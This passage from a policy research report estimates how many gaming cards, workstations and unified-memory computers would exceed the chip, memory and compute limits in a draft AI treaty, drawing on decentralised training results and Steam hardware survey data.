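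About 75 RTX 5090s match the dense 16-bit throughput of 16 H100s. But gaming cards have more memory relative to their speed than an H100 does, so a collection of them reaches the memory limit first. The table gives the smallest number of identical cards that exceeds each limit.

| Card | Cards to exceed the speed limit | Cards to exceed the memory limit |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090, 32 GB | 76 | 41 |
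| RTX 4090, 24 GB | 96 | 54 |
| RTX 5080, 16 GB | 141 | 81 |
| RTX 3090, 24 GB | 223 | 54 |
| RTX 3070, 8 GB | 390 | 161 |

Unified-memory computers reach the memory limit sooner still. Eleven DGX Sparks, with 128 GB each, would be enough.

The speed limit is somewhat ambiguous too, because the draft also expresses it as a total processing performance of 253,184, the measure used in the export rules. The two versions are equivalent for an H100, but it would take only 38 RTX 5090s, at 6,704 each, to exceed the second.

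### The reasons for 16 chips and 10^24 FLOP

Scher and colleagues chose the cluster limit to fit their limits on training. They calculate that 16 H100s, running at half their 8-bit peak, would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring begins, and two years to reach 10^24, where the ban begins. An unmonitored cluster could therefore do small training runs but would be impractical for a prohibited one. A cluster of gaming cards would be slower because the draft's memory limit would allow at most 40 RTX 5090s. If these matched the speed Luo and colleagues achieved with theirs, they would need about two weeks to reach the monitoring threshold and nearly four years to reach the ban threshold.

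The limit was also meant to leave hobbyists alone. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and very few individuals own that many. This argument is weaker for gaming cards. Forty-one RTX 5090s would cost about $82,000 at the launch price of $1,999 each, plus the computers to put them in, although shops have often charged more. That is far beyond a normal household's budget, but a university lab or an animation studio could well have that many. A games café with 81 RTX 5080s would be above the limit even if nobody used them to train models.

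The limit was set higher because small clusters are hard to find. Scher and colleagues think data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about 1,000 chips and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. They say a limit of 16 is already challenging to enforce but may have to fall to 8. At that level, the limit would cover a cluster of 21 RTX 5090s.

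The draft caps training compute at 10^24 FLOP as a proxy for what models can do. The institute would prefer to limit models' abilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict them before training. The cap is slightly below the compute used to train models near the state of the art in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues expect models below the cap to be safe with the algorithms of that time, and wanted some margin in case algorithms improved.

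The draft sets a separate limit for existing models. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download the weights of many of them. Governments can't recall those weights, but they might be able to prevent large modifications, so the draft bans further training that uses more than 10^23 FLOP.

Some critics think a limit of 16 chips is much too strict. The largest known training runs of 2025 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP and did not cause a catastrophe. At half their 16-bit peak, 16 H100s perform about 8 × 10^15 operations per second, so they would need about 2,000 years for a run that large. On this view, governments could allow 64 chips, because an unmonitored cluster of 64 would still need around 50 years to match those runs, even if algorithms became ten times as efficient.

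But the draft's cap is 500 times lower than those runs, and training in 8 bits doubles an H100's speed. Together, they reduce the training time from 2,000 years to two.

How low the cap needs to be depends mostly on how far one trusts the draft's ban on research that would improve algorithms. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, the tenfold improvement the critics allow for would take about two years, and in less than six years a run of 10^24 FLOP could match the largest runs of 2025. A low cap is therefore reasonable if algorithms keep improving. If the research ban worked well, the cap could probably be a good deal higher.

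The census matters more if the research ban fails. Scher and colleagues warn that consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if the trend continued. They doubt that governments could monitor these computers, and think it would be wrong to do so even if it were possible.

### Are gaming cards AI chips?

Supporters of chip tracking often argue that it would hardly affect the public. Scher and colleagues expect only small side effects from monitoring chip factories, because today's AI chips are easy to tell apart from phone chips. Data-centre chips have circuits for matrix multiplication and large amounts of high-bandwidth memory, an expensive kind stacked next to the processor. Gaming cards have the same kind of circuits but use cheaper memory, so a rule covering only chips with both features would exclude them.

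The fastest gaming cards, however, are within about tenfold of an H100, and some supporters of the agreement accept this. The H100 has 4.7 times the dense 16-bit throughput of an RTX 5090, 6 times that of an RTX 4090 and 8.8 times that of an RTX 5080. It has only 2.5 times as much memory as the RTX 5090. The RTX 5080's graphics cores are about as fast as an H100's, but their speed is mostly irrelevant to training. Claims that an AI chip is thousands of times faster than a consumer's machine rely on a comparison with ordinary processors, which nobody would choose for training.

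Both claims can be true. Tracking would hardly affect the public if the definition of an AI chip excluded gaming cards, but the draft is unclear on this. It defines AI chips as those designed primarily for AI, but lists graphics processors and NPUs as examples and says the term may include other hardware that people can repurpose. An annex, not yet written, would have to define the term more precisely.

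For the cluster limit, this ambiguity makes little difference to most people, since almost nobody keeps 41 RTX 5090s at home. It matters much more for new chips, because the draft requires inspectors to track every new AI chip until someone installs it in a declared cluster. If gaming cards were AI chips, this rule, read literally, would stop shops from selling them to the public. The institute presumably doesn't intend that, given its concern for hobbyists. The notes to the draft also call for reasonable efforts to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent, which would include an order for five RTX 5090s.

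### Can scattered devices act as one cluster?

Chips in different buildings can train a model together. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two cases that people often confuse. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates several distant data centres. In decentralised training, many contributors provide the hardware and no central body coordinates the work. Large companies have a practical reason to use distributed training, because a single site may not have enough electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how one run could use a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometres. Those sites would be huge, so a cluster rule would cover each of them anyway. Decentralised training is the case that matters for consumer devices.

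The main obstacle is slow home internet. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) takes 60 Mbit/s as a typical upload speed. The modified servers that Luo and colleagues used could move data between RTX 5090s about 7,500 times as fast.

In the simplest form of shared training, every participant has a full copy of the model and trains it on different text. After each batch, they exchange gradients to keep the copies identical. At 60 Mbit/s, this exchange takes ten minutes for a model with 600 million parameters. For a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, each exchange would take about eight days and the whole run 5,000 years.

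Participants can avoid most of this traffic by synchronising less often. In DiLoCo, a 2023 method, each participant trains alone for up to 500 steps before sharing the accumulated changes, which cuts the traffic 500-fold with only a small loss of quality. But the participants' copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, and the problem gets worse as more people join. Epoch AI cites results in which going from one participant to eight was equivalent to losing a third of the training compute. It extrapolates that a network of 10,000 participants might need six times as much compute as a data centre to produce an equally good model.

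Participants can also send less data each time. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run over the internet in which participants trained alone for 30 steps and then shared only the largest changes. Out of every 4,096 values, they sent 64, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. This took 896 bits, 146 times fewer than the 131,072 needed to send every value at 32 bits. Each participant's software stored whatever it had not sent and added it to a later update. Synchronising took 70 seconds for every 20 minutes of computation.

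These methods still require each participant to hold the whole model, so gaming cards can train only small models this way. At 16 bytes per parameter, full training of a 72-billion-parameter model takes more than 1,100 GB of memory. Lidin and colleagues expected each participant to have at least eight B200s, Nvidia data-centre chips with about 180 GB each. One server with eight B200s would exceed the institute's cluster limit.

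Pluralis Research avoided the memory problem by splitting the model across machines. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a 40-day training run in May and June 2026 that produced Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters. The company divided the model's layers into seven stages, and each machine held only one. A machine processed a piece of text and sent the intermediate results to a machine holding the next stage. Uncompressed, these results came to 671 megabits for each piece of text, which would take more than three seconds to send over a 200 Mbit/s connection. The company designed the model so that the results could be compressed 100-fold without losing information.

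Several machines held copies of each stage. To keep these copies similar, the machines sharing a stage averaged a random 5% of their weights every 20 steps while training continued. Machines could join or leave at any time, and there were 669 arrivals and 607 departures over the run.

Slow connections matter less for larger models. Doubling a model's width doubles the data that passes between stages but quadruples the computation within each one, which leaves more time to send the data. But a larger model also needs more stages if each machine has limited memory, and more stages add delays.

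### The largest models trained over the internet

Most of the largest models trained this way relied on data-centre hardware. The table includes INTELLECT-1, from 2024, for comparison. The compute figures for Consilience and Covenant-72B are estimates that assume six operations per parameter per token.

| Model | Year | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
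| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Data-centre: up to 112 H100s |
| Consilience | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | Probably data-centre, given the model's size |
| Covenant-72B | 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | Data-centre: up to 20 participants at once, each with at least eight B200s |
| Pluralis-8B | 2026 | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 3.1 × 10^22 | Mixed: mostly gaming and workstation cards among contributors |

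In March 2026, Lidin and colleagues described the training of Covenant-72B over the internet as the largest run of its kind. The model answered 67.1% of questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Meta's Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model trained in a data centre on nearly twice as much text, scored 65.6%. Two earlier internet-trained models, INTELLECT-1 and Consilience, scored only 32.7% and 24.2%, where guessing would give 25%. Internet-trained models have clearly improved, although matching a 2023 model is a modest achievement by now.

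Pluralis-8B is the most relevant training run for a census of consumer devices. Of the 330 machines that contributors provided, 55% had RTX 4090s or RTX 5090s, 23% had workstation cards, and 22% had the L40S, a data-centre card. The run processed 63% as many tokens per unit of available computing power as a conventional H100 cluster, although machines kept joining and leaving.

Even so, Pluralis itself ran all the machines for the first and last stages and four for each stage in between. If its machines were all equally fast, outside contributors supplied only about 44% of the computing power. The contributors' machines had a median of 504 GB of main memory and 703 Mbit/s of download speed, which suggests that many were servers with gaming cards in them rather than typical home computers. The run shows that gaming cards can train a fairly large model over the internet, but it is weaker evidence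 that ordinary gaming PCs in people's homes could do the same.

Scattered devices may be better suited to reinforcement learning, because generating attempts at a problem takes a lot of computation and little communication. In 2025, Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines to generate attempts for INTELLECT-2, a reasoning model based on an existing 32-billion-parameter model. The machines could use a slightly outdated copy of the model, so they didn't have to wait for each update. Kryś and colleagues note that INTELLECT-2 seemed to perform worse than the existing model, possibly for reasons unrelated to the decentralised training.

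### How the rules would apply to pooled devices

The Pluralis-8B run had about 39,700 TFLOP/s of computing power, equal to 40 H100s. Under the institute's draft, its machines would have counted as a covered cluster because they worked together over a network, even though most contributors had only one or a few cards. The run would also have needed approval because it used three times the 10^22 FLOP at which monitoring begins. The 2023 order would not have applied to a pool outside a single data centre, however large.

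A limit on training runs applies wherever the chips are, but enforcing it requires someone to hold responsible. Finding that party would be easy for Pluralis-8B, because one company started the run and decided who could join. The New York bill defines "person" broadly enough to include a "group of persons acting in concert", so it might also cover volunteers with no company behind them. Enforcing it against hundreds of people in different countries would be harder. Kryś and colleagues point out that no training network is fully decentralised yet, though some developers are aiming for that.

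For now, decentralised training runs use too little compute for this to matter under existing laws. Covenant-72B used about a 200th of California's threshold and Pluralis-8B about a 3,000th. Epoch AI found that the compute used in the largest decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models, but it doesn't expect them to catch up this decade. It doubts that such projects can attract enough hardware, which it considers a harder problem than the technical ones.

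The best precedent for attracting hardware is Folding@home, a project in which volunteers lend their computers to simulate proteins. Kryś and colleagues report that it had about 280,000 graphics processors at its peak. Epoch AI calculates that a network with the same total speed could do 2 × 10^25 FLOP of training in 100 days, twice the EU's threshold for systemic risk and 20 times the institute's cap. Simulating proteins is very different from training a model, so this is only a rough guide.

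Today's cards are also much faster. If 280,000 RTX 5090s achieved the 24% utilisation of the Pluralis-8B run, they would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 80 days. Nobody has tried anything close to this, and the resulting model would probably be worse than one trained in a data centre with the same compute. The run would also need far more participants than Pluralis attracted, since requests to join its run came from only 612 internet addresses. Kryś and colleagues call for a precise estimate of how much computing power consumer graphics cards could pool, which would first require the number of cards at each speed.

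## How many gaming graphics cards exceed each level?

About 150 million graphics processors in gaming PCs probably have at least 8 GB of their own memory, about 31 million have at least 16 GB, and about one million have 32 GB. Roughly 16 million reach 100 TFLOP/s and one million reach 200. The true numbers could easily be half or nearly twice these estimates.

The estimates combine the Steam survey with shipment figures because the survey gives the share of PCs with each graphics card but not the number of PCs, and shipment figures don't show how many cards reach a given level.

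### What the Steam survey covers

Valve, which owns Steam, asks a sample of users each month to share details of their computers. Taking part is optional and anonymous. Jon Peddie Research, a firm that tracks graphics hardware, points out that Valve gives percentages without a sample size and that the data mainly represent people who play games at home.

The November 2025 survey from Valve (2025) counts PCs of every kind, including many without a gaming card. Nearly 13% of the PCs had a graphics chip listed as a laptop model. About another 11% were listed under the name of an integrated graphics processor, which is built into the main processor and uses the computer's main memory. This group includes the Steam Deck, Valve's handheld console. A further 2% were Macs. Integrated graphics and Macs belong with unified-memory computers, so the count of gaming cards has to leave them out.

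Separating laptops from desktops is harder. NVIDIA labels its recent laptop chips, but older ones such as the GTX 1650 have the same names as desktop cards. Where the names differ, the hardware often differs a lot too. The desktop RTX 4080 has 16 GB of memory, while the laptop version has 12 GB and is much slower.

The Steam survey misses some gaming cards. It reports one graphics processor per PC, so it leaves out the second card in a PC with two. It also leaves out servers full of gaming cards, like those that trained Puro-2B, because nobody plays games on them.

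### Memory in November 2025

The November 2025 survey is a good place to start because Valve's memory figures became erratic soon afterwards. The table converts the survey's percentages into PCs per 100 million on Steam.

| Graphics memory | PCs at this level or above, per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 32 GB | 0.6 million |
| 24 GB | 2.8 million |
| 16 GB | 10.9 million |
| 12 GB | 30 million |
| 8 GB | 67 million |

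These figures come from a section of the survey that reports only memory sizes. Another section lists about a hundred graphics processors by name, so readers can check one section against the other.

The card list and the memory section match fairly well at the upper levels. The three listed cards with 24 GB (the RTX 4090, the RTX 3090 and AMD's RX 7900 XTX) add up to 1.8% of PCs, while the memory section shows 2.2% with exactly 24 GB. The RTX 5090, which has 32 GB, is in 0.34% of PCs, while the memory section shows 0.59% with 32 GB. Macs and less common cards, which the list groups under "Other", could account for both gaps.

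The check at 16 GB is less exact because the RTX 5060 Ti and RTX 4060 Ti come with either 8 or 16 GB, and Valve doesn't separate the two versions. The listed cards that come only with 16 GB total 6.2%, and these two models total another 3.8%. Apart from unlisted hardware, the true share should therefore be between 6.2% and 10%, and Valve's 8.1% is in the middle of that range.

The 12 GB figure looks too high. Valve put 19.2% of PCs at that size, but the listed cards with 12 GB add up to only about 13%. This doesn't affect the steps in the census much, but it shows that the memory section had problems before 2026.

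### Why the 16 GB share tripled

Eight months later, the survey seemed to show a very different population of PCs. HotHardware reported that 25.90% had 16 GB of graphics memory in July 2026, making that size more common than 8 GB for the first time. According to TechRadar (2026), the 16 GB share was 6.8% in August 2025, and 36% of PCs had 16 GB or more by July 2026.

| Survey | 16 GB | 8 GB |
|---|---|---|
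| November 2025 | 8.1% | 33.4% |
| July 2026 | 25.9% | 25.3% |
| August 2026 | 26.9% | 25.7% |
| September 2026 | 27.2% | 26.7% |

The September figures are from Valve (2026), whose page also gives each item's change since August. Subtracting those changes gives the August figures used here and below.

Part of the explanation is that Valve changed how Steam reports graphics memory in early 2026. According to release notes reproduced by Steam Deck HQ (2026), a test version of Steam from 24 February fixed an error that gave some cards a memory size of −1. It also made Steam report the graphics processor with the most memory when a PC has more than one. Simulation Daily lists both changes in the March update for all users.

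The second change could easily distort the results. Many gaming PCs have both a graphics card and an integrated graphics processor. Windows normally lets an integrated processor use up to half of the main memory, or 16 GB in a PC with 32 GB. If Steam counts that shared memory as graphics memory, such a PC will appear to have 16 GB of graphics memory even if its card has only 8 GB.

HotHardware similarly guessed that integrated graphics made up much of the 16 GB figure, or that Steam was counting main memory as graphics memory in some PCs.

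The September survey contains strong evidence of this kind of mistake. Listed models that normally have 12 GB, such as the RTX 5070 and the RTX 3060, add up to 15.9% of PCs, but the memory section lists only 13.1% at 12 GB, so Steam must have assigned some of these PCs to another size. The section also lists 1.0% of PCs at 22 GB, although no mass-market graphics card has 22 GB. Adding a 6 GB card's own memory to 16 GB of borrowed memory would give 22 GB, but this explanation is only a guess.

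The February change can't explain the whole rise, because the rise started earlier. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s RTX 5050 Finally Crawls Onto Steam’s Hardware Survey* (2026), which apparently describes the January survey, already ranks 16 GB second, behind 8 GB. The 8 GB share had fallen to 29.57% by then, according to Notebookcheck (2026).

Better detection of AMD cards may also have contributed. TweakTown's *More PC gamers are using GPUs with 16GB of VRAM than 8GB* (2026) credits it with part of the rise. TweakTown's *GeForce RTX 5070 joins the RTX 3060* (2026) noted that AMD's RX 9070 XT, a 16 GB card, was missing from the January list even though it seemed to be selling well in several markets. By August it was in 1.4% of PCs. Sales of one model can't grow that quickly, so Steam had probably been recording many of these cards under a generic name.

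### How much of the rise was real

The list of cards gives a much lower figure for 16 GB than the memory section does.

| Share of PCs | November 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Listed cards that come only with 16 GB | 6.2% | 7.9% |
| Listed cards that come with 8 or 16 GB | 3.8% | 5.4% |
| Valve's share for 16 GB | 8.1% | 26.9% |

Even if every card in the second row had 16 GB, the total for August would be 13.3%. The "Other" category made up 9.4% of PCs that month. Assuming that everything in it also had 16 GB would raise the total to only 22.7%, and that assumption is unrealistic because the category includes many old and weak chips.

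A more realistic estimate assumes that a little under half of the cards in the second row have 16 GB. That assumption reproduces the November 2025 figure almost exactly and gives about 10.3% for August 2026, so the real rise was probably two or three percentage points rather than the apparent 19. Some of that rise would come from AMD cards that Steam had previously failed to identify.

Shipments lead to the same conclusion. Jon Peddie Research counted 44.8 million desktop graphics cards shipped in 2025, or about 30 million every eight months. If there are 250 million gaming PCs, the central estimate reached below, the apparent rise between November and July would mean 44 million more PCs with 16 GB cards, which is more than all the desktop cards shipped worldwide in that time. With only 130 million PCs, it would still mean 23 million more, or about three quarters of all shipments, even though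 the RTX 5070 (12 GB) and RTX 5060 (8 GB) were among the most popular new cards.

In November 2026, the 16 GB share reportedly fell back to 17.1%, although the exact number is less certain than the reversal. *Zmiana warty na Steamie* (GRYOnline.pl) reported that 8 GB was again the most common size and that Valve had probably changed how it sorts memory sizes. Judd (2026), in *Steam Hardware Survey*, also thought the "extreme swings" looked more like a sampling error or a change in detection than a change in what people own.

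For these reasons, the count below uses the card list for 2026 and treats Valve's memory figures for that year as unreliable. Using those memory figures would have made the number of gaming cards with at least 16 GB about three times too high.

### The month when the RTX 5070 tripled

The card list has also had problems. In February 2026, the RTX 5070's share rose from 2.87% to 9.42% in a single month (Khan, 2026, *Latest Steam Hardware Survey Reveals NVIDIA RTX 5070 Share Grew by 228%*).

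The RTX 5070's 6.5-point rise in one month can't have been real growth. The card's share rose from 1.32% to 2.23% between July and November 2025, according to HotHardware's *GeForce RTX 5070 Cracks Top 10 GPU List In Steam Survey* (2025). At that rate, gaining 6.5 points would take more than two years. Even with only 130 million PCs on Steam, the rise would mean about 8.5 million more RTX 5070s in a month, while manufacturers ship fewer than 4 million desktop cards of all kinds in an average month.

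Valve's change in memory reporting, which TechSpot linked to the jump, seems unlikely to be the main cause. The change reached only users of the test version, in the last days of February, and correcting memory sizes shouldn't cause other cards to be counted as RTX 5070s.

A change in who took the survey is a better explanation. Khan noted that the share of Chinese-language users rose sharply that month, and that the share of PCs with 32 GB of main memory rose by 19 percentage points. By April, the shares were back to normal and the older RTX 3060 led the list again with 3.99%, according to The FPS Review's *Trends from the April 2026 Steam Hardware Survey* (2026). The survey also showed large one-month changes in February 2025, which HotHardware's *Steam's New Hardware Survey Shows Big Changes* (2025) advised readers to treat with caution.

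A similar but smaller shift happened in September 2026, and this time Valve's page gives enough detail to see what kind of PCs were responsible. The share of users with Steam in Simplified Chinese rose by 7.4 points, and the RTX 5070's share rose from 3.6% to 5.9%. If a new group of Chinese-language PCs made up about 10% of the sample, enough to produce the rise in Simplified Chinese, and the other 90% matched the August sample, then 27% of the new group would need to have an RTX 5070, and about 60% would need to have an RTX 5070, RTX 5060 Ti or RTX 5060.

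No ordinary group of PC owners is that uniform. Internet cafés would fit the pattern because they buy many identical machines at once, though this can't be confirmed from the survey. If they are the reason, the surge was a sampling error, but the cards exist and normal months might include too few of these cards.

The October survey reversed much of this. The share of PCs with 32 GB of main memory fell by more than five points (Tom's Hardware, *Steam Survey shockwaves felt as proportion of 32GB RAM systems drops*). Schroth (2026) reported in *November Steam Survey* that the RTX 5070 and RTX 3060 tied at 3.78% in October and that the RTX 5070 moved narrowly ahead in November. The October figure is close to August's 3.6%, so August seems to be a fairly normal month and the best recent one to use for the count.

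### Sorting the cards by speed

Valve doesn't publish speeds, so counting the cards above each speed level requires a specification for each listed card. NVIDIA's tables give the dense 16-bit speed of twelve models. For its other RTX 30, 40 and 50 series cards, that speed is twice the speed of the graphics cores, and for the older RTX 20 series it is four times. AMD publishes 16-bit speeds for its cards.

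The next table sorts the August 2026 list this way. The shares are estimates based on Valve's figures and the manufacturers' official speeds.

| Dense 16-bit throughput | Listed cards | Share of PCs |
|---|---|---|
| 200 TFLOP/s or more | RTX 5090 | 0.4% |
| 100 to 200 | RTX 4090, 5080, 4080 SUPER; RX 9070 XT, 9070, 9060 XT, 7900 XTX, 7900 XT | 6.0% |
| 50 to 100 | RTX 5070 Ti, 5070, 4080, all RTX 4070 models, 3090, 3080 Ti, 3080, 2080 Ti; RX 7800 XT, 7700 XT | 13.9% |
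| 10 to 50 | Other RTX cards, laptop chips, the GTX 1660 family, most other AMD cards since 2019 | 48.0% |
| Not counted | Slower cards, integrated graphics, Macs, everything under "Other" | 31.8% |

About 6.4% of PCs reach 100 TFLOP/s, 20% reach 50 and 68% reach 10. Nearly half of the PCs above 100 TFLOP/s have AMD cards, although Judd reports that AMD's share of all graphics processors in the November 2026 survey was only 19.2%. A regulator who looked only at NVIDIA's products would miss many of the cards above that level.

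Several popular cards are just below a level. AMD rates the RX 9070 XT at 195 TFLOP/s, less than 3% below the 200 TFLOP/s level. It has more than three times as many users as the RTX 5090, so counting it would more than quadruple the number of cards at that level. The RTX 5060 Ti, at 47 TFLOP/s, is also just below a level. Cards can run well above their official clock speeds, as Chips and Cheese found with the RTX 5090, so both of these probably reach the next level in practice.

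The precision of the running total matters even more. Rating NVIDIA's cards at their faster speed, which uses a 16-bit running total, would raise the share of PCs at the 200 TFLOP/s level from 0.4% to 3.3%.

The choice of month matters much less. Using September's figures instead of August's would raise the share at 50 TFLOP/s from 20% to 23%, because of the extra RTX 5070s, but would barely change the share at 100 TFLOP/s.

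### How many gaming PCs are there?

Converting these shares into a number of cards requires the number of gaming PCs, which nobody publishes. Jon Peddie Research reports that more than 25 million people are on Steam at any given time, which gives a rough minimum. Valve reported 132 million monthly active users for 2021, but that figure is five years old, and the number of users doesn't exactly match the number of PCs because some people have two and others share one.

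A total for Steam also leaves out people who have a gaming card but don't use Steam. Shipment figures include their cards, so they are a useful check. Shipments have stayed fairly steady, with 44.8 million desktop cards in 2025, 12.5 million in the second quarter of 2026 and 11.2 million in the third. However, they don't measure how many older cards are still in use.

Jon Peddie Research forecasts the installed base of desktop graphics cards, but its forecasts have changed a great deal. An early forecast was 119 million cards in 2028, a later one was 152 million in 2029, and the latest is 193 million in 2030.

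If these three figures were all correct, the number of cards in use would grow by 74 million in two years. About 45 million cards are shipped each year, so owners would have to retire fewer than 8 million a year, out of well over 100 million, and a card would have to last about fifteen years. The firm has evidently revised its estimate of how many cards people buy or how long they keep them, so the three figures are better read as a range for one uncertain quantity than as a trend.

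The range is plausible. At the 2025 rate of shipments, an average card life of 2.7 years would give 119 million cards, and 4.3 years would give 193 million. AI Impacts' best guess of six years would give 269 million.

About 63% of the PCs in the August survey have desktop cards. If gaming PCs outside Steam have the same mix of hardware, the middle forecast of 152 million cards would correspond to about 240 million gaming PCs, the lowest to 190 million and the highest to 305 million.

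The newest cards provide a second estimate of the total that doesn't depend on how long cards last. Desktop cards from the current generation, NVIDIA's RTX 50 series and AMD's RX 9000 series, were in 15.2% of PCs in August 2026. Manufacturers had shipped about 77 million desktop cards of all kinds since the start of 2025, assuming about 12 million in the first quarter of 2026. Many were older models, which shops kept selling after the new ones came out. If half of the 77 million were from the current generation and all of those were in use, there would be about 250 million gaming PCs. If 70% were from the current generation, there would be about 350 million.

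The two methods agree reasonably well, so the central estimate is 250 million. The high estimate is 350 million. The low estimate is 130 million, which would be correct if Steam had the same number of users as in 2021 and nobody outside it had a gaming card. That is probably too pessimistic, but it is the only estimate that needs no assumption about shipments.

### Gaming laptops

Laptops add many devices at the lower levels but almost none at the upper ones. Chips that NVIDIA sells only for laptops were in about 15% of PCs in August 2026. The central estimate of 250 million PCs therefore includes about 38 million gaming laptops, with a range of 20 to 53 million. The true number is somewhat higher because this count misses older laptops whose chips have the same names as desktop cards.

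About 23 million of these laptops have at least 8 GB of graphics memory, but none of the listed laptop chips has 16 GB. Only two of the listed chips, the laptop versions of the RTX 4080 and RTX 5070 Ti, can reach 50 TFLOP/s, and they need enough power and cooling from the laptop to do so. Together they are in 0.6% of PCs, or about 1.5 million laptops.

Faster laptops exist, such as those with the 24 GB laptop version of the RTX 5090, but that processor is too rare for Valve to list. The rarest graphics processors on the list are each in about 0.15% of PCs. A rule with limits of 16 GB and 50 TFLOP/s would therefore apply almost entirely to desktops, while a limit of 8 GB would cover tens of millions of laptops.

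### The count at each step

The counts in the table are the low, central and high shares multiplied by 130, 250 and 350 million PCs, respectively. They include desktop gaming cards and gaming laptops, but not professional cards or computers with unified memory. All of the table's numbers are estimates.

| Step | Share of PCs (low / central / high) | Low (millions) | Central (millions) | High (millions) |
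|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 GB | 57% / 60% / 67% | 74 | 150 | 235 |
| 16 GB | 10.1% / 12.5% / 15.5% | 13 | 31 | 54 |
| 24 GB | 1.9% / 1.9% / 2.8% | 2.5 | 4.8 | 9.8 |
| 32 GB | 0.41% / 0.41% / 0.59% | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| 96 GB | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 TFLOP/s | 66% / 68% / 73% | 86 | 170 | 256 |
| 50 TFLOP/s | 20.3% / 20.3% / 23.3% | 26 | 51 | 82 |
| 100 TFLOP/s | 6.4% / 6.4% / 7.0% | 8.3 | 16 | 25 |
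| 200 TFLOP/s | 0.41% / 0.41% / 0.59% | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 TFLOP/s | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The low and central memory shares come from the August 2026 card list. At 16 GB, the low share leaves out every model that also comes in an 8 GB version, the central share includes a little under half of these cards, and the high share includes them all. At 8 GB, the low share leaves out a few models that also come with less memory. The high shares at 8, 24 and 32 GB come from Valve's memory section for November 2025 and are probably too high, because that section includes some Macs and integrated graphics.

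The high shares for speed include cards that fall just short of a level. The high share for 100 TFLOP/s includes the RTX 4080, and the one for 50 TFLOP/s includes the RTX 5060 Ti and the two fast laptop chips. At 10 TFLOP/s, the low share excludes the GTX 1660 family, which barely reaches that level, and the high share adds half of the "Other" category. At 200 TFLOP/s, the high share is the same as for 32 GB, because the RTX 5090 is the only gaming card that reaches either level. It excludes the RX 9070 XT, whose inclusion would raise the central count from 1.0 million to 4.5 million.

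Most of the uncertainty comes from the number of gaming PCs, for which the high estimate is 2.7 times the low one. The shares usually vary by much less. A reliable count would improve every row, and Valve could probably supply most of it from its own records.

The number of cards falls much faster than the limits rise. Raising the memory limit from 8 to 16 GB removes about four fifths of the cards, and raising it to 24 GB removes about 85% of the rest. For speed, the biggest proportional drop is between 100 and 200 TFLOP/s, where the number of cards falls from about 16 million to one million. Those million cards still have a lot of computing power. The 280,000 RTX 5090s in the earlier comparison with Folding@home would be more than a quarter of all RTX 5090s in use.

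Counting by card model also shows how many cards meet both a speed and a memory limit. In the central estimate, a rule covering cards with at least 24 GB and 100 TFLOP/s would apply to about 3.9 million cards, which are the RTX 5090, the RTX 4090 and the RX 7900 XTX. If meeting either limit were enough, the rule would cover about 17 million. Nearly all of the additional cards are fast ones with less than 24 GB, since the RTX 3090, which meets only the memory limit, adds just 0.9 million or so.

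The counts at 24 GB and above are more likely to be too low than too high. People buy the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 for AI work as well as for games, often several at a time, and servers that use them probably never run Steam. The estimate includes gaming PCs without Steam, but on the assumption that they have the same mix of cards as PCs with it. If 300,000 RTX 5090s were in servers and workstations without Steam, the central count at 32 GB would be 1.3 million instead of 1.0 million.

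## How many workstations and unified-memory computers exceed each level?

About 75 million Macs, other unified-memory computers and professional graphics cards probably have at least 16 GB of accelerator memory, more than twice the number of gaming cards at that level. About 1.7 million reach 100 TFLOP/s, roughly a tenth of the number of gaming cards that do. Both estimates are for the end of September 2026. They are less certain than the gaming estimates because buyers choose how much memory these machines have, and shipment totals don't show what they chose.

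### Plenty of memory, less speed

Professional cards are similar to gaming cards but have more memory, and are sold to engineers, animators and researchers. Unified-memory computers use shared memory, which is cheaper than a graphics card's memory but slower to read. The table compares both with the fastest gaming card.

| Device | Accelerator memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Dense 16-bit throughput (TFLOP/s) |
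|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | 32 | 1,792 | 209.5 |
| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell | 96 | 1,792 | 252 to 504 |
| DGX Spark | 128 | 273 | about 125 (estimate) |
| AMD Ryzen AI Max+ 395 | up to 128 | 256 | about 59 (estimate) |
| MacBook Air, M5 | 16 to 32 | 153 | about 13 to 16 (estimate) |
| MacBook Pro, M6 | 16 to 32 | 153 or 170 | 16 or more (estimate) |
| Mac Studio, M5 Max | 36 to 128 | 460 or 614 | about 50 to 65 (estimate) |
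| Mac Studio, M5 Ultra | 96 to 512 | 1,200 | about 100 to 130 (estimate) |

The Mac Studio's memory sizes come from MacRumors' *M5 Max vs M5 Ultra*, and its bandwidths come from Apple's *Mac Studio* specifications. Apple (2026) announced the M6 MacBook Pro in October. Tsai (2026) points out in *MacBook Pro (M6, 2026)* that the 16 GB version has slower memory than the 24 and 32 GB versions.

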